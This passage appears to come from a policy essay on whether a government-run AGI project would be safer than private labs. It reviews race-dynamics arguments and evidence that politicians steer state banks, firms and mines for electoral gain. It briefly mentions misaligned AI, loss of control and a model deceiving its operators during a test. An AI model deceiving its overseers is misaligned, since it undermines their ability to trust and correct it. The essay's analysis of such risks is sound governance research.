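Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. In "IIId. The Free World Must Prevail", he argues that a two-year lead over China would be completely different from a two-month lead. With two months, the United States would have no margin for safety and would almost certainly race ahead without restraint. With two years, it could use part of its lead for safety, for example by pausing for six months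 while AI systems were improving very quickly, or by moving much of its computing power to safety research.

Private labs could not easily do this, because any lab that stopped alone would fall behind the others. Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could keep up with problems that change every week. He therefore expects, in *IV. The Project* of Situational Awareness, that the leading labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort by 2027 or 2028. This need not involve formal nationalization, and the labs' relationship with the government might resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin with the Pentagon. He is not confident that the government would be competent, but he thinks leaving superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to start-ups would be worse.

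His argument shows that a lead gives the owner room for safety, but not that the owner would use it. In the toy model, a comfortable lead helps only if it lowers $a$, the value of still more advantage. It probably would for a government that wants to be secure from attack, but it might not for a politician who gains votes from each new record. If she justified the project to voters as a way to beat China, a pause would also look like a betrayal of its purpose.

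In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) thinks that a US project would probably ultimately aim to reach AGI before America's adversaries. Some US officials have already publicly ranked speed above alignment. She would keep that goal but let the project abandon it if necessary. Under her design, technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the project would need to make a positive case for safety before each new stage of development. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model. This design might work well, but the board would take control rights away from the president, and politicians in Shleifer and Vishny's account always want to keep those rights. The politicians who would have to create the board therefore have good reasons not to.

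*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that there would be no safe lead. It accepts the premise behind the race, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, it argues, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could make their nuclear deterrents useless. They would have to act before it was finished, and could attack data centres, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, in the hope of keeping the war limited.

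Good security would not solve this, because rivals who cannot steal the project's work have more reason to attack, and rivals who can steal it will keep up and erase the lead. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons rivals might not attack. The rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the chips, power plants and researchers would be hard to hide. Or the rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then it would be too close for the United States to have a lead it could use for safety.

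This argument is strong against anyone who believes in both a decisive advantage and a calm two-year lead, but much weaker if AI changes military power gradually, as electricity did. Rivals could then keep up by adopting the technology a little later, and would have less reason to start a war over a laboratory. But the case for a national project would also be weaker. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a less direct danger, that a race would add to existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

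Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a state could rationally choose a terrible risk. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control, a disaster that threatens human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad as loss of control. It will go ahead because building carries the smaller risk. This is the case $e=1$ in the race model. The United States would hold back if it could get the 20 percent risk below 10 percent, for instance through an agreement that it could verify.

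They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by matching the other's choice, and should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

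This result depends heavily on the value of 2 for winning alone. If that value were more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think it is much lower, because the winner would still risk war, losing control of its own system, and a small group using that system to take over the country. But they assume a state that cares above all about its survival. On the political view, a politician makes the choice, and might enjoy most of the glory of winning while bearing a small part of those risks. Both leaders could then prefer to race even if both countries would be better off holding back.

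Aschenbrenner objects to an agreement for a different reason. He thinks either side could break it too easily, since a few months of secret work might bring a permanent advantage. The arms treaties of the 1980s were stable, he says, because both sides kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating. Katzke and Futerman reply that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have worked under these conditions before. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well a state could hide a dangerous project, and cheaper training would strengthen Aschenbrenner's case.

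### One project, many projects, and who owns them

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, weighs these effects against each other. A single project would end the race between Western labs, but it would also end the competition that leads labs to examine each other's models for faults and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Regulation could also slow several labs down without merging them. For both reasons, the gain from ending domestic racing might be modest.

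A single American project could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Combining all the chips would speed up the project and might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause later. But China could combine its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently, and might also blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. Better protection against theft would help, but a single project would be a more tempting target.

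Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought tentatively conclude that centralization would probably be bad, mainly because it would concentrate too much power in one organization close to the government. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thought it much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for even a small reduction in racing. They also think that how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

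Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are far more worried about misaligned AI, but they favour an international halt over either a US national project or lightly regulated private development. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both. Compared with private development, they think a national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would get hold of dangerous models, but would increase the risks of war and a lasting authoritarian regime. These ratings are judgements, but they fit the distinction between safety and security: state control would make theft and misuse harder without making the models themselves easier to control.

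*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares four ways to own an AGI project. Bostrom prefers one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy. The host government would regulate these companies and promise not to seize them.

| Model | Owners | Main difficulties, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| National project, like the Manhattan Project | One government | Gives rivals a stronger reason to build their own; leaves out 95.8% of the world's people if the owner is the US |
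| Joint research centre, like CERN | Several governments | Slow to set up; hard to keep secrets with staff from many countries |
| Treaty organization, like the satellite consortium Intelsat | Governments, with votes largely according to investment | No private investors with an interest in protecting it from seizure by the host |
| Open global investment | Private and public shareholders worldwide | The host may still restrict exports, so rivals may not rely on it |

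Foreign shareholding would in effect reduce $e$. If Chinese investors owned part of an American lab, its success would be less of a loss to China. Bostrom thinks this would make rivals a little less desperate, but not enough at present for them to give up their own projects. Shares would not protect rivals if the United States kept the strongest models for its own army. Intelsat's history supports his caution, since the Soviet Union and other socialist countries set up a competing system, Intersputnik.

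Bostrom's comparison also weakens the safety case for state ownership. A leading developer can pause only if nobody is close behind, and he notes that a government could ensure this without owning the developer, by licensing one company and forbidding the rest. The government has roughly the same means of suppressing competition under each model. Public ownership would then matter for safety mainly through the goals of whoever decides whether to pause. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes sharing that decision among the United States, its allies and companies, which he thinks could be safer and less hostile than a project run by one state. However, China would also face a larger bloc, which could worry it more.

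### What determines how much blame a politician expects

The race model assumes that each team suffers the whole loss from a disaster, but a politician might feel only a share $q$ of it. A disaster is then worth $1-q$ to her instead of 0. If we rescale her payoffs so that success is again worth 1 and disaster 0, a rival's success is worth $1-e/q$, so she behaves as if her enmity were $e/q$. A politician with an enmity of 0.2 who feels a fifth of the loss will therefore cut safety as much as one who feels the full loss but thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

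Timing alone could make $q$ that low. Suppose an accident caused by this year's shortcuts is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, and the next election is two years away. Only a fifth of the expected harm then comes before the vote, so $q$ is 0.2 even if voters assign blame perfectly. The benefits of an early release come immediately. A president in a second term will not face the voters again, although she may still care about her party or her reputation.

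Voters must also find out what happened. Competing labs have the skill and motive to expose each other's failures, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, and a merger would end that competition. A classified lab could keep an accident secret for years.

The best evidence on how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra combined county results from US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They tested whether each county's vote for the president's party changed with spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. The party gained votes where the government spent more on relief, but gained no detectable votes from spending on preparedness.

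Healy and Malhotra then compared preparedness spending with later damage and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of future harm. Yet the federal government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness. A politician who counts each dollar spent as a dollar lost will decline to prevent $15 of harm only if she expects credit for less than a fifteenth of it. With $q = 1/15$ and $a = h = 1$, the lab in the toy model would devote 1/16 of its effort to safety.

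That calculation goes further than the evidence supports. The $15 is an average, and officials may not have known how good the investment was. The preparedness budget was also less than a dollar per person per year, so voters may not have noticed it and might have rewarded a larger programme. But voters would find it harder to notice a safety test inside a government lab than a levee they can see from the road.

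Sean Gailmard and John Patty, in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), showed with a formal model that voters could reward relief more than prevention without being short-sighted. Before a disaster, voters cannot tell whether a politician is paying for protection they need or handing money to her friends. After it, the need for relief is obvious. The remedy for AI depends on which explanation is right. Better information will not help much if voters are short-sighted, but if they are suspicious, public results from independent testers could convince them that a three-month delay was necessary, and the politician would have less to lose by ordering it.

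Voters are also less short-sighted than a simple account would suggest. *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, 2011) estimates that the German government's response to the Elbe flood of August 2002 gained the governing Social Democrats about 7 percentage points in the affected areas at the election a month later, and that about a quarter of this gain lasted until the next election in 2005. But voters were grateful for relief, which does not help a politician who prevents a flood.

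Blame for an accident, which $q$ measures, also differs from credit for prevention. A government that neglected preparedness could still lose votes after a flood, though relief gives it a chance to win some of them back. After a limited AI accident, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals, a government could do the same with compensation and emergency repairs. After a permanent loss of control, it would have no relief to offer, and there might be no election in which voters could punish it. Electoral blame is therefore least reliable for the accidents with the largest $h$.

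### Would state ownership raise the blame?

Public worry about AI would not necessarily raise $q$. People can tell a pollster they are very concerned about AI without giving anything up, and still vote on the price of food. Voters also notice a lost job or a higher electricity bill sooner than a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a model that deceives its operators during a test.

Donors and campaign groups often follow an issue more closely than voters do, so they could make a politician careful about AI safety even if few voters were thinking about AI. Groups funded by the AI industry could push her to be less careful.

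When private companies build the models, politicians can blame those companies for any accident. The president would have no such excuse if a government lab's model caused one. State ownership could therefore raise $q$ and make her more careful. It would also give her a stronger reason to hide accidents, along with the power to classify information about them. State ownership would do more for safety if someone outside her control could publish what went wrong.

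## Loan and employment data on what state-owned firms pursue

The models assume that politicians want something from the firms they control. Few politicians would admit to this, so economists infer a state firm's goals from its behaviour. Banks are especially useful because every loan has a price, and many companies borrow from a state bank and a private bank at the same time. Sapienza first issued her study of Italian banks under the title *What Do State-Owned Firms Maximize?*

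### Two loans to the same company

State banks held 58 percent of Italian bank assets in 1995. Italian banks shared a database that gave each company a risk score. Sapienza used loans that 85 banks made between 1991 and 1995. She matched each company's loan from a state bank with a private bank's loan to the same company in the same year. If there was none, she used a private bank's loan to a company of similar size with the same score, industry and region. In 88 percent of the pairs, both loans went to the same company. She compared only ordinary credit lines, leaving out long-term, secured and subsidized loans. Because the database gave state and private banks much the same information about a borrower, any difference in what they charged was likely to come from a difference in their aims.

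State banks charged 0.23 percentage points less than private banks. This simple comparison understated the discount, because state banks were bigger on average and bigger banks tended to charge more. After Sapienza adjusted for the banks' size, their bad loans and local competition, the discount was 0.44 points. Private banks charged these companies about 3.3 points above the prime rate, so the discount was roughly an eighth of that markup.

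All three views can explain a discount, so Sapienza looked at who got it and where it was largest.

| What Sapienza found | Social view | Agency view | Political view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts for companies that could borrow more from private banks | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
| Larger discounts in the south | Fits | Hard to explain | Fits |
| Larger discounts for big companies | Hard to explain | Fits | Fits |
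| Larger discounts where the bank's party was stronger | Hard to explain | Hard to explain | Fits |

A welfare-minded bank would help companies that private banks turned away. But the companies in the sample were using less than 14 percent of their private credit lines on average, so most could have borrowed more. Sapienza could not rule out a subtler policy, in which the state gave companies one cheap loan to get a project started and left them to pay market rates for the rest.

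Before adjustments, the discount was 0.45 points in the south and 0.18 in the north. The south was poorer, had four times the north's unemployment rate, and had more political patronage. Careless management would not readily explain the larger discount there. The largest fifth of companies got 0.28 points off and the smallest fifth got 0.16, although small companies usually have more trouble borrowing. A manager hoping for his next job might favour a big company, and so might a politician who wanted its employees' votes.

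Sapienza tested the political view more directly using Italy's system for appointing the heads of state banks. Until 1993, a committee chose them, and parties held seats on it according to their strength in parliament. The committee filled 131 top posts in three meetings at the end of 1992. Sapienza used newspapers to identify the party of the chairperson at 36 state banks, then compared the interest rates each bank charged with the vote share of its chairperson's party in each borrower's province.

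The Christian Democrats' vote ranged from 7 percent in Bolzano, in the far north, to 52 percent in Avellino, near Naples. Sapienza estimated that a national bank with a Christian Democratic chairperson charged 0.125 points less in Avellino than in Bolzano. Because she compared each bank with itself, differences in how much banks charge overall cannot explain the result.

This is Sapienza's best evidence for the political view, but the effect is small. By her estimates, if a party's share of a province's vote rose from zero to a third, interest rates there would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, out of a total discount of 0.44. The real effect may be larger, because a province's vote is a crude guide to who a politician's friends are. She concludes only that the political view explains some of what the banks did. One of her results favours the social view. Private banks charged 0.63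 points more in the province with the least competition than in the one with the most, while state banks charged only 0.44 points more.

None of this required orders, because a chairperson who owed the job to a party could guess what the party wanted. The head of a government AI lab could likewise rush a release to please the president who appointed him, and investigators would find no instruction to do so.

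### Lending in election years

Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, looked for political influence on lending by the ten largest banks in each of 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. He counted a bank as state-owned if the government controlled at least 20 percent of it. For years when voters chose the head of government, he compared the change in lending at state banks with the change at private banks in the same country. This comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between the two kinds of bank, such as lower efficiency, and of anything that affects all of a country's banks equally in an election year.

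In the 19 emerging markets, state banks' lending rose relative to private banks' lending in election years, by 5.5 percent of the state banks' assets. That is about 11 percent of a state bank's loans, or 0.5 percent of the median country's GDP per bank per election. Dinç found no such difference in the year before or after an election.

More than half of that gap came from private banks. His estimates imply that private banks' loan growth fell by 3.1 percent of assets in election years, while state banks' loan growth rose by 2.4 percent. Dinç found no sign that private banks made up for the drop afterwards, as they should have if they had only delayed lending because they were nervous about the election. This weakens the defense that state banks were keeping credit flowing while private lenders waited. The result was less certain in some other samples. For example, when he compared equal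 numbers of state and private banks, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

Dinç found no election effect in the 17 developed economies. Richer democracies may keep politicians away from their banks, but measures of institutional quality did not explain the difference. He suggests that the test was weaker there because local governments owned many of the state banks, and their politicians cared about local elections.

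### Rewarding allies and punishing opponents

A national total can hide a lot of political lending. Bircan and Saka (2018), in *Lending Cycles and Real Outcomes*, found that Turkish state banks reduced their total lending before local elections and increased it afterwards, the opposite of what Dinç's results would suggest. But their quarterly figures for each province showed that the banks were moving credit between provinces. Where the mayor faced a close race, state banks lent more than private banks if the mayor belonged to the national ruling party, and less if the mayor came from the opposition.

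The social view does not easily explain this pattern, because a company's need for credit does not depend on its mayor's party. The shift appeared in loans to companies but not in loans to consumers, which is consistent with a government trying to influence jobs. In contested opposition provinces, industries that relied heavily on state banks lost employment, sales and assets before the election. Among these industries, those that had been most efficient lost the most credit. The gains in contested ruling-party provinces were not statistically significant. Bircan and Saka also could not rule out that companies changed their own plans because they expected the government to reward or punish them.

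Turkey had tried to prevent this kind of interference. After a banking crisis between 1999 and 2001, it gave its central bank independence and created an independent bank regulator. Its 2002 agreement with the International Monetary Fund called for a politically independent board at two of the three state banks that took deposits, and for plans to privatize all three. The government kept a controlling stake in each. An independent regulator can check whether a bank has enough capital, but it has no obvious reason to object if the bank makes sound loans in one province instead of another. An AI regulator could have the same problem with a state lab that passed every required test but assigned its best researchers to the government's top priorities.

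Brazilian politicians seem to have used loans to move jobs. Carvalho (2014), in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, studied manufacturing plants and found that companies eligible for loans from government banks hired more people in politically attractive regions just before competitive elections. These companies also borrowed more from government banks, on favourable terms. Employment by firms in other regions later grew more slowly, so at least some of the new jobs came at the expense of jobs elsewhere.

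### State firms outside banking

Germany has thousands of municipal companies that run services such as buses, waterworks and swimming pools. Most are exempt from public borrowing limits, and ordinary public finance statistics leave them out. In *Doubling Down Political Budget Cycles*, Asatryan, Christofzik and Nover (2026) studied more than 10,500 of these companies using data from 2002 to 2019. German states hold their municipal elections in different years, which let the researchers separate the effect of an election from that of a nationwide boom.

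Politicians might like to spend through municipally owned companies because few people watch them, but voters might not credit politicians for what the companies build. Asatryan and colleagues found that the companies' investment followed the electoral calendar about as closely as the municipalities' own spending did. Company investment peaked in the year before an election, when it was 6.96 euros per resident, or roughly 4 percent, higher than in the election year. The peak probably came early because projects such as new tram lines take time to become visible. Companies and municipalities together invested over a billion euros more in each pre-election year, with about a third of the increase coming through the companies.

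The increase was especially large in services that people notice, such as public transport, nursery education and sport. It was smaller in companies without a clear majority owner. Part of it may be harmless, since a town loses little if it builds a nursery a year early. But Asatryan and colleagues also describe research by Alok and Ayyagari on large projects in India, which found that state firms announced more and bigger projects around elections while private firms did not. It also found some evidence that the extra projects were worth less than they cost.

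These German results suggest that politicians in rich countries may still influence state firms, even though Dinç found no effect there. Li and colleagues, in *Political Investment Cycles of State-Owned Enterprises* (2020), found a much larger effect in 25 European countries, where state firms raised their investment by about 29 percent of the average in national election years. The effect was larger in close elections and in countries with weak institutions. Asatryan and colleagues point out that the study covered only some state firms and matched even locally owned ones to national elections. The true effect in a well-governed country may therefore be closer to the German figure.

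The evidence on partial ownership does not quite fit the Shleifer-Vishny model, in which a politician who controls a profitable firm gets it to employ more unneeded workers if private shareholders own the profits. Inoue's study of Brazilian water companies, cited by Asatryan and colleagues, found that state firms employed more people in election years, but that the effect was smaller where private investors owned part of the company. The most likely explanation is that those investors had some control as well as a share of the profits. If so, private shareholders in a partly state-owned AI lab would restrain politicians only to the extent that those shareholders had power over its decisions.

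### What happened when Chile took over private firms

A frontier lab could come under state ownership through nationalization, but most economic research on ownership changes covers sales of state firms. *When the State Takes Over* (González and Prem, 2026) studies one of the largest nationalization programmes in a democracy. Salvador Allende's government, which ruled Chile from November 1970 to September 1973, raised state firms' share of GDP to 39 percent in 1973, from about 14 percent in 1965. The government wanted to break up monopolies and direct profits towards social goals.

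González and Prem read about 400 annual reports from 71 large companies, 32 of which the government took over. Before 1971 the two groups had followed similar trends. Afterwards the nationalized companies' return on assets fell by 11 percentage points, or about 60 percent of its earlier level, compared with private companies in the same sector. Their sales fell by much less, so higher costs probably caused most of the decline.

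Lower profits were partly what the government intended, so they do not show whether the companies were serving the public. The lost profits do not seem to have gone to workers as higher wages. In a survey of Santiago households, González and Prem found that employees of state firms earned about 20 percent more than similar private employees until 1971 but had lost this advantage by 1972. This evidence is only indirect because the survey did not distinguish newly nationalized firms from older state firms.

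The United States may also have contributed to the nationalized companies' poor results. President Richard Nixon's government was trying to damage Chile's economy, and trade between the two countries fell sharply. Nationalized companies became much less likely to report importing goods, and González and Prem think international relations could be the main reason they did poorly. A country that nationalized an AI lab could also lose trade if foreign suppliers or customers stopped trusting it, although the United States would be much harder to isolate than Chile was.

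González and Prem found the damage in manufacturing, where owners and the opposition fought the government hardest. They found no clear harm in industries that the government considered strategic, such as energy, mining and transport. An AI lab would count as strategic, so this is mildly encouraging about its competence, though the finding is based on few firms. The finding is not evidence about safety, because the company reports measured profits and trade.

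The takeovers may also have lost the government votes. In the January 2026 version of the paper, González and Prem estimated that support for Allende's coalition fell by about 2 percentage points more in municipalities with more exposure to nationalized firms. By April they were calling this evidence only "suggestive". If the estimate is right, voters can hold a government responsible for a state firm's failures, at least when the failures affect their wages and shops.

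### Slower growth and steadier credit

La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2002), in *Government Ownership of Banks*, argued that the public is not better off overall when politicians use state firms for votes. They collected data on the ten largest banks in each of 92 countries and found that countries with more state ownership in 1970 had slower growth in later years, mainly because productivity grew more slowly. By their estimates, state ownership 10 percentage points lower was associated with annual growth 0.23 percentage points higher.

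This comparison is weak because countries differ in many ways besides who owns their banks. Unreliable courts, for example, may leave a country with few private banks, a government that steps in to replace them, and slow growth. In that case the social view would explain the state banks. Panizza (2021), in *State-Owned Commercial Banks*, therefore followed the same countries over time. He found no robust link between state ownership of commercial banks and later growth, and his estimates were more often positive than negative. State ownership also did not predict banking crises. Governments tended to take over banks after a crisis, which may be why earlier researchers saw the two together.

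Körner and Schnabel, in *Public Ownership of Banks and Economic Growth*, reach a conclusion between these two. They found that public banks harmed growth only in countries with both undeveloped finance and weak political institutions. In highly developed countries, the effect was zero or positive. This weakens any argument that state ownership of an American lab would be harmful simply because state banks have coincided with slow growth elsewhere.

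State banks also have a record of helping in recessions. Private banks lend less when the economy shrinks, which is when many companies need credit. Panizza confirmed earlier findings that state banks in emerging and developing economies cut lending less, and he found that industries with many workers did relatively better in recessions where state banks were common. This is close to the purpose of a state bank under the social view. State banks in those economies were less profitable than private ones between 1995 and 2009, but Panizza found no difference in more recent data.

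Steady lending during recessions is consistent with the political view, because a government that wants to be re-elected and one that wants to prevent unemployment will both tell their banks to keep lending. Studies of elections are more informative because they cover cases where the two motives lead to different loans.

### Which government owns the firm

A state firm's goals can also change when a different party takes power. Esade's *Can politics harm firm performance around the world?* summarizes an analysis of 1.8 million yearly observations of firms in 131 countries. State firms performed better financially under right-wing governments than under left-wing ones, apparently because the left put more weight on social goals. The difference shrank when other parties could block the government's plans, as state firms then did better under the left and less well under the right.

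Checks on a government therefore make a state firm's goals more moderate without necessarily making them better. A hostile Congress might slow a president who wanted to rush an AI lab, but it might also block one who wanted to spend more on safety. A state firm's pursuit of profit is also a poor guide to how much politicians use it for electioneering. Asatryan and colleagues found that the German investment cycle was stronger where right-wing parties had a majority on the council, although the results in Esade's summary would suggest that such councils run their companies more like businesses.

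Esade also gives examples of owners who used state firms to lead on a social goal. Norway required gender quotas on the boards of its state firms three years before it imposed them on private ones. The partly state-owned Dutch bank ABN AMRO stopped lending to tobacco and coal-mining companies and lobbied other banks to do the same. A government that cared about AI safety could similarly require a new test at its own lab before it had the votes to require the test everywhere.

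### What carries over to an AI lab

Studies from Italy, Turkey, Brazil, Germany and elsewhere provide strong evidence that politicians steer the firms they control. The studies of lending, hiring and investment are more convincing than the comparisons of growth or profits, because there are few explanations other than politics for a bank lending more generously when the mayor belongs to a particular party.

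But the politicians in these studies wanted votes and jobs, and the harms were things like more expensive credit and misplaced investment. None of them had to decide whether to accept a small chance of a catastrophe. A politician who would move loans to a friendly province might still be horrified at the idea of releasing a dangerous AI model, especially if she and her family would be among the victims. The data show that electoral motives can affect a state firm's decisions, but not how strong those motives would be against the risk of a catastrophe.

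Employment would also matter less, since a frontier lab has far fewer employees than a railway or a steel company. Building its data centres would still create some local jobs, as NASA's space centres did. The closest equivalent to a cheap loan would probably be cheap computing power. If a state lab couldn't meet demand for its models, it would have to decide which companies, universities and regions to serve first, and it could favour the government's friends, as Turkish banks did.

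Dinç gives several reasons why banks are more open to political influence than other state firms, and most of them also apply to AI labs. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a loan is sound, so a bank can disguise a political one. The cost of a bad loan may not appear until the loan is due, which can be after the election. Banks also deal with the whole economy, which gives politicians many favours to hand out. Outsiders would find it at least as hard to judge whether a lab had tested a model enough, and the harm from too little testing could also appear after an election.

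This behavior would be much harder to detect in a government lab than it was in banks. Dinç had more than a thousand yearly observations of banks in emerging markets, and his result still became uncertain when he changed the sample. A lab that released four models a year would release sixteen in a presidential term, only four of them in the election year, so a rush before the vote would be difficult to tell from chance. Bad lending also shows up in a bank's accounts. In 1995, bad loans amounted to 57 percent of capital at Italian state banks, compared with 30 percent at private banks. A lab's accounts might show no comparable sign of skipped safety tests until one of its models caused an accident.

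## Whether state-owned facilities follow safety rules

Inspectors' records provide more direct evidence about safety than the behaviour of banks that favour politicians' friends, which rarely causes deaths. Governments run many power plants, waterworks and mines under the same safety rules as private companies, so the records of the two can be compared.

### American power plants, hospitals and waterworks

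In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) used US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records to compare public and private facilities that do the same job. For the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants (11 percent government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18 percent government-owned) from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they followed 4,277 water utilities (89 percent government-owned) from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. They adjusted for facility size, past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

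| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking Clean Air Act rules | 9% more likely | 11% of facilities |
| High-priority air violations | 20% more likely | 5% of facilities |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | 0.15 per utility per year |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | 0.69 per utility per year |
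| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely (could be chance) | |

The first two gaps are smaller than they sound. Each is about one extra violator per hundred facilities, so no one could tell who owned a power plant from its record. Public and private violators of the air rules were about equally likely to face some kind of sanction, but they differed in how often they had to pay.

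Public water utilities did worst relative to private ones on monitoring violations, which occur when staff fail to take samples, report a problem quickly or tell the public about it. This gap is probably the most informative one for an AI lab because managers control these things. A health violation can occur through little fault of the manager, for example because the utility's river is dirty.

When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant, perhaps because the group mixed facilities as different as town incinerators and aluminium smelters. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. The federal government owned only 15 of the 346 public power plants, so there is much less evidence about the kind of owner a national AI lab would have.

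### Why a public agency can break rules more cheaply

Konisky and Teodoro assume that a facility follows a rule when following it costs less than breaking it. New filters cost the same for a public power plant as for a private one, but a private company can usually pass the expense on to its customers. The manager of a public plant has to persuade politicians to raise prices or find the money elsewhere, and voters may resent it.

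A public manager also risks less by breaking the rule. A private violator can lose customers and investors as well as paying a fine. A fine on a city's waterworks falls on the people whose water the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator cannot credibly threaten to close the waterworks. Konisky and Teodoro give the example of the US Navy, which the EPA could not realistically shut down for polluting.

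A public agency can also turn to politicians for help. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government corporation, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, then won an exemption from Congress. Regulators know this can happen. They may also depend on an agency's services or sympathize with its managers as fellow public servants, so they find it harder to punish an agency than a company. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested in 1977 that people who want more regulation might therefore have to leave daily management in private hands.

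This explanation is plausible, but the data show only how often facilities broke rules and were penalized, not why. Some public utilities may serve places where the job is harder in ways the adjustments missed. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky warned against reading the results as a simple case for privatization, which he said can reduce accountability and lead to overspending on infrastructure.

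Fines would probably work even less well on a federal AI lab than on a city's waterworks. When the EPA fines a city, the city loses the money. If one federal agency fined another, the money would come from the Treasury and could go back to it. A contractor that ran the lab for a fee would have more to lose from a fine than a federal agency would.

### Deaths in Chinese coal mines

Chinese coal mines seem to show the opposite, and the difference is far bigger. Shaoguang Wang's *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006) compares state mines with small mines run by townships, villages and individuals. In the 1990s, 4,000 to 5,000 people died each year in the small mines, where the death rate was almost ten times that of state mines. Among state mines, the large "key" mines were consistently safer than those under local governments. The key mines' safety record in 2004 resembled Japan's in the mid-1980s,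 while the local state mines were about ten years further behind.

Ownership was probably not the main reason. Most individually owned mines had fewer than ten workers. The operators were often farmers with little safety training, and because the government kept closing small mines, they had reason to make money quickly rather than invest in ventilation. Some of the small mines belonged to townships and villages, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate public from private owners. It suggests that money, skill and the expectation of staying in business matter a great deal for safety. A frontier AI lab, whether public or private, would have more of all three than a village mine.

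State mines also became much more dangerous when the government wanted coal above all else. About 700 people a year died in them during the first eight years of the People's Republic of China. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for very rapid industrialization, coal output doubled in 1959 and rose by another 37 percent in 1960. Deaths in state mines reached 5,098 in 1959 and 6,036 in 1960, probably, Wang thinks, because eager local governments hastily opened hundreds of mines with little regard for safety.

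The state could also make its mines safer by spending money on them. Between 1981 and 1985 it spent 1.15 billion yuan on safety equipment, and yearly deaths in key state mines fell from 2,183 in 1979 to 978 in 1990. Progress mostly stopped in the 1990s, when state mines lost their subsidies and had to compete. From 1996 to 2000 they were supposed to spend 840 million yuan a year on one group of safety measures, but spent less than half of that. Safety can therefore suffer under a state owner either because the owner puts output above all else or because it leaves managers short of money.

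### Changing the supervisor but not the owner

Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, studied whether death rates in key state mines changed with the level of government that supervised them. In March 1998, the central government gave provincial governments control over these mines. In February 2001, it set up a national agency and took back safety supervision. Jia and Nie compared death rates between those two dates with those in 1995–1997 and 2001–2005.

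Death rates rose sharply while the provinces were in charge. The rates were about twice as high in provinces where the vice-governor responsible for safety was a native of the province. Jia and Nie assumed that a native could more easily strike corrupt deals with mine managers, because such deals depend on trust. They also found fewer deaths where more newspapers circulated, though they considered circulation a rough measure of media exposure.

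Coal prices were falling during the same three years, as Wang's account shows, so the mines also had less money for safety. This could explain part of the rise in deaths, but it doesn't as easily explain why provinces with native officials did worse. The published version, Jia and Nie (2017), says only that decentralization "is correlated with" more deaths, but it keeps the finding about officials' local origins.

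### Companies with friends in government

A company can have influence over its inspectors without being state-owned. In *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang (2015) examined publicly listed Chinese companies in mining, chemicals, metals, construction and other dangerous industries from 2008 to 2013. They counted a company as politically connected if one of its top executives had been a mayor or vice-mayor of its city, or a provincial or national official of at least that rank. The sample contained 1,475 company-years and 1,332 deaths.

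Connected companies had 0.084 deaths per 1,000 workers a year, compared with 0.024 at the others. Connected companies were larger and did more dangerous work, but after adjustments their death rate was still two to three times as high. Fisman and Wang also found the difference when they compared the same company in years with and without a connected executive. Lasting differences between companies therefore cannot explain it, though changes at a company that led it to hire a former official might.

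Politically connected companies had larger state shareholdings on average, but adjusting for this did not change the result. The danger seems to have come from access to officials, which a private company can get by hiring former officials. A private AI lab that employs many of them could therefore be as hard to inspect as a state lab.

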